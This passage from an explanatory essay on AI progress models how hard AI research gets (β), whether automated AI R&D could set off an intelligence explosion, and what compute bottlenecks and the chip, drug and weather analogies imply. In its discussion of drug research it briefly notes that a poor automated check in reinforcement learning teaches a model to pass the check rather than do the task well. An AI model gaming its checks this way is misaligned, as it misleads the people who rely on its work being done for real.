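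The split may overstate training compute's contribution in recent years, given how little training compute grew at OpenAI. Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning explain much of the difference. Both are new methods and also new ways to use compute. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that models solved steadily more of its cybersecurity tasks as it allowed more compute per task, and reports that newer models make better use of the extra compute. The benefits of methods and compute therefore multiply, so percentages can't completely separate them.

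Discovering new methods also takes compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 and final training runs used the other 10%.

The forecasts of 2023 and 2024 were mostly right that larger models of the same kind would bring smaller gains. But better methods cut the compute needed to match GPT-2's loss about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, by Cunningham and colleagues' figures. Heat engines had a similar history, in which each design approached its limit while new designs kept raising efficiency.

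### How fast AI research gets harder

New methods could become harder to find. The formula from the chip industry measures this with β, the growth rate of research effort divided by the growth rate of the technology's level. For AI, that level is usually algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little compute a model needs to reach a given performance.

Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and research effort have both tripled every year, which makes β equal to 1, so each doubling of efficiency takes twice as much research as the last. Tadepalli studies the compute needed to run models rather than to train them, and his figures imply a β of about 0.93. He also collects earlier estimates. The next table converts the central values of those estimates to β and compares them with Bloom and colleagues' figures for chips and the economy.

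| Field | β | Research needed for each doubling, compared with the last |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | 0.2 | 1.15 times |
| Training language models | 0.5 | 1.4 times |
| Computer vision | 0.8 | 1.7 to 1.8 times |
| Running language models | 0.9 | 1.9 times |
| Chess programs | 1.2 | 2.3 times |
| American economy | Above 3 | At least 8 times |

By these estimates, each doubling raises the difficulty of research much more in AI than it did in chips. AI has progressed quickly anyway because research effort tripled every year, while research effort in chips grew by 7% a year.

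If β is 1 and research effort stopped growing today, efficiency would rise in a straight line, reaching about 6.5 times its present level after five years. If it kept tripling every year, it would reach 243 times its present level. The analogy is strongest here, because AI progress depends on growing research effort even more than chip progress did.

The estimates are rough. Tadepalli's 95% interval corresponds to a β from 0.4 to 2.2. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) warns that the estimates all come from years when compute was growing fast. Some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from the extra compute, in which case the true β is higher.

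### When the technology does the research

AI differs from chips, medicines and wheat in that it can do some of the research itself. Suppose AI did all of it. A model that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many copies, so research effort S grows in proportion to efficiency A. The chip formula then becomes

g_A = αA^(−β) × A = αA^(1−β)

Each improvement speeds up the next if β is below 1, even with no new chips or people, but progress slows down if β is above 1. Most estimates of β for AI are too close to 1 to settle which will happen.

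Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about AI risk since the early 2000s, argued in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) that the history of human research can't settle the question either, because chips improved for decades while the brains of the people designing them stayed the same. He argued that the answer depends on the return on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much smarter a system becomes by using its intelligence to improve itself.

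His evidence came partly from human evolution. Our ancestors' brains roughly tripled in size over a few million years, and successive gains in ability don't seem to have taken longer and longer to evolve. He inferred that returns to better brains didn't fall steeply over that range. This is weak evidence about AI, because nobody can measure how much ability each step added, and natural selection favors traits that lead to more surviving children, not better research.

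By contrast, the philosopher David Thorstad doubts in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that self-improving AI could keep accelerating long enough to leave human intelligence far behind. He argues that good ideas become harder to find, and that the slowest part of any process with many parts eventually limits the speed of the whole. He thinks such an extraordinary claim needs much stronger evidence than its supporters have given.

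Chips are one of Thorstad's examples of ideas becoming harder to find, but they don't help his case much. The β for chips is 0.2, far below 1, so in this model chips that designed their successors would have improved faster and faster. The growing difficulty of finding ideas rules out runaway growth only if it rises faster than AI's ability to find them. His point about bottlenecks is stronger, because it applies whatever β is.

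### Two models of automated research

Tadepalli's model includes one kind of bottleneck. It divides AI research into many tasks that all have to get done, some of which only people can do. Making AI more efficient helps until those human tasks limit the pace of research, as in Amdahl's law. Giving AI more of the tasks isn't enough by itself either, because a fixed number of chips then has to cover more work. Progress accelerates by itself only if AI both becomes more efficient and takes over human tasks fast enough.

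He expresses each condition as a return that has to exceed 1. His central estimates are 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for taking over tasks. When he varied all the inputs over the range of published evidence, both conditions held in 49% of cases. He stresses that the data are too poor to treat this figure as the probability of such an acceleration.

To get 3.45, Tadepalli assumes that a model can do every research task up to a certain length and none that are longer, so that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work. METR's results call this into question, because GPT-5 always failed a third of the tasks near its time horizon, and later models still lacked judgement. Short tasks that need good judgement could stay with people for a long time.

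Cunningham and colleagues instead measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one number. In their model, AI progress sustains its own acceleration if each extra point on the index makes AI research at least 15% more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues estimated the actual figure by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. In an Anthropic survey, staff said AI made them about four times as productive. If the 16-point improvement accounted for all of that gain, each point raised productivity by about 9%. Passing the threshold would have taken roughly a ninefold gain over the same 16 points. The researchers think the fourfold figure is probably an exaggeration, but also that each point is worth more than it used to be.

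Below the threshold, AI's own contribution isn't enough to keep progress accelerating without more chips and researchers. Companies are still adding both, so progress won't necessarily slow.

### AI's share of the work

AI does a growing share of the research. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude, under human supervision, had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

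AI can lead a quarter of the work without speeding it up by much. If AI did 26% of the existing work instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. The gain could be larger if AI also helps people with the rest, or does useful work that nobody would otherwise do. Newsroom America mentions a heavily redacted METR study from November that suggested AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic.

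Newer models also help researchers more than slightly older ones. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot study in which people had eight hours to make a training program run faster, with help from either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight.

Choosing experiments takes more judgement than speeding up a program. In *TasteVal* (2026), Jaffe and Sherburn had Claude Opus 5.5 and 24 human experts design experiments for eight open-ended AI research problems, and the same coding agent ran them all. Opus 5.5 used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on each problem, and this efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. This result is hard to reconcile with the useless tests that models designed for METR, unless models have good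 judgement where an experiment soon shows whether they were right and poor judgement elsewhere.

### Waiting for experiments

Even a very good AI researcher has to wait for its experiments to run. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, shows that the answer depends heavily on whether extra researchers can make up for a shortage of compute. If they can, a growing population of AI researchers could set off an explosion, provided that ideas don't get harder to find too quickly. Otherwise, the shortage limits research effort however many AI researchers there are, and an explosion could happen only if each discovery made later ones so much easier that human researchers alone could have set one off.

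Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate this from spending at AI companies, but Cunningham and colleagues describe the results as inconclusive. Tadepalli leaves experimental compute out of his model, so his 49% figure would probably be lower if he included it.

The *TasteVal* results weaken the bottleneck argument but don't refute it. A researcher who picks experiments 2.3 times as well can learn as much from fewer than half as many, which is like having more chips. But some methods show their value only in very large models. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that algorithmic progress has been about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models and only 1.5-fold for small ones. Experiments on small models may therefore miss some of the most valuable ideas.

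AI may also find the quick improvements first. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect spurts, in which AI rapidly improves the parts of the process it is good at but is then held up by the rest. Observers could mistake such a spurt for the start of runaway growth, or the slowdown after it for a lasting halt in progress.

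### What carries over from each case

Lenski's bacteria are the case least like AI, because their mutations are random and nobody can add more generations to a day, while AI developers choose what to try and can pay for more attempts. But the bacteria show that a smooth curve can continue while its causes change. AI time horizons similarly kept doubling when companies moved from larger models to reinforcement learning.

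Weather forecasting, like AI, uses a lot of compute. Its methods also changed suddenly, and the new models learned from data that the old ones had produced, much as reasoning models build on ordinary language models. The limit of two to three weeks on forecasts exists because small errors in the starting state grow. It would apply to an AI that tried to forecast next month's weather, however intelligent it was. It doesn't apply to most AI work, because a model that writes a program or proves a theorem can check each step before going on.

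Software testing is a good guide to AI reliability, because rare mistakes are hard to measure in both software and AI models. METR doesn't publish the length of task that models complete 99% of the time, partly because measuring it would require many more tasks. But testers repair one fault at a time, while a single training run can remove many kinds of mistake.

Poor laboratory tests hold back drug research, and AI has a similar problem with tasks that require judgement. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, and a poor check teaches a model to pass the check rather than do the task well. New drugs compete with cheap generics, and new AI models face a roughly similar problem because they have to be better than older ones that now cost very little. The rules are much looser for AI, which needs no equivalent of a ten-year clinical trial, although local opposition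 helped to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

Of the other cases, chips are the most similar to AI in how progress was achieved. Developers could use scaling laws to predict that a larger model would have a lower loss, much as engineers could use Dennard's rules to predict that a smaller transistor would work better. Companies in both industries kept up the pace by spending more. When Dennard's rules stopped working, chip makers needed a new invention for each step, and people had to come up with all of them. AI companies may need as many inventions, but their models can already help find them.
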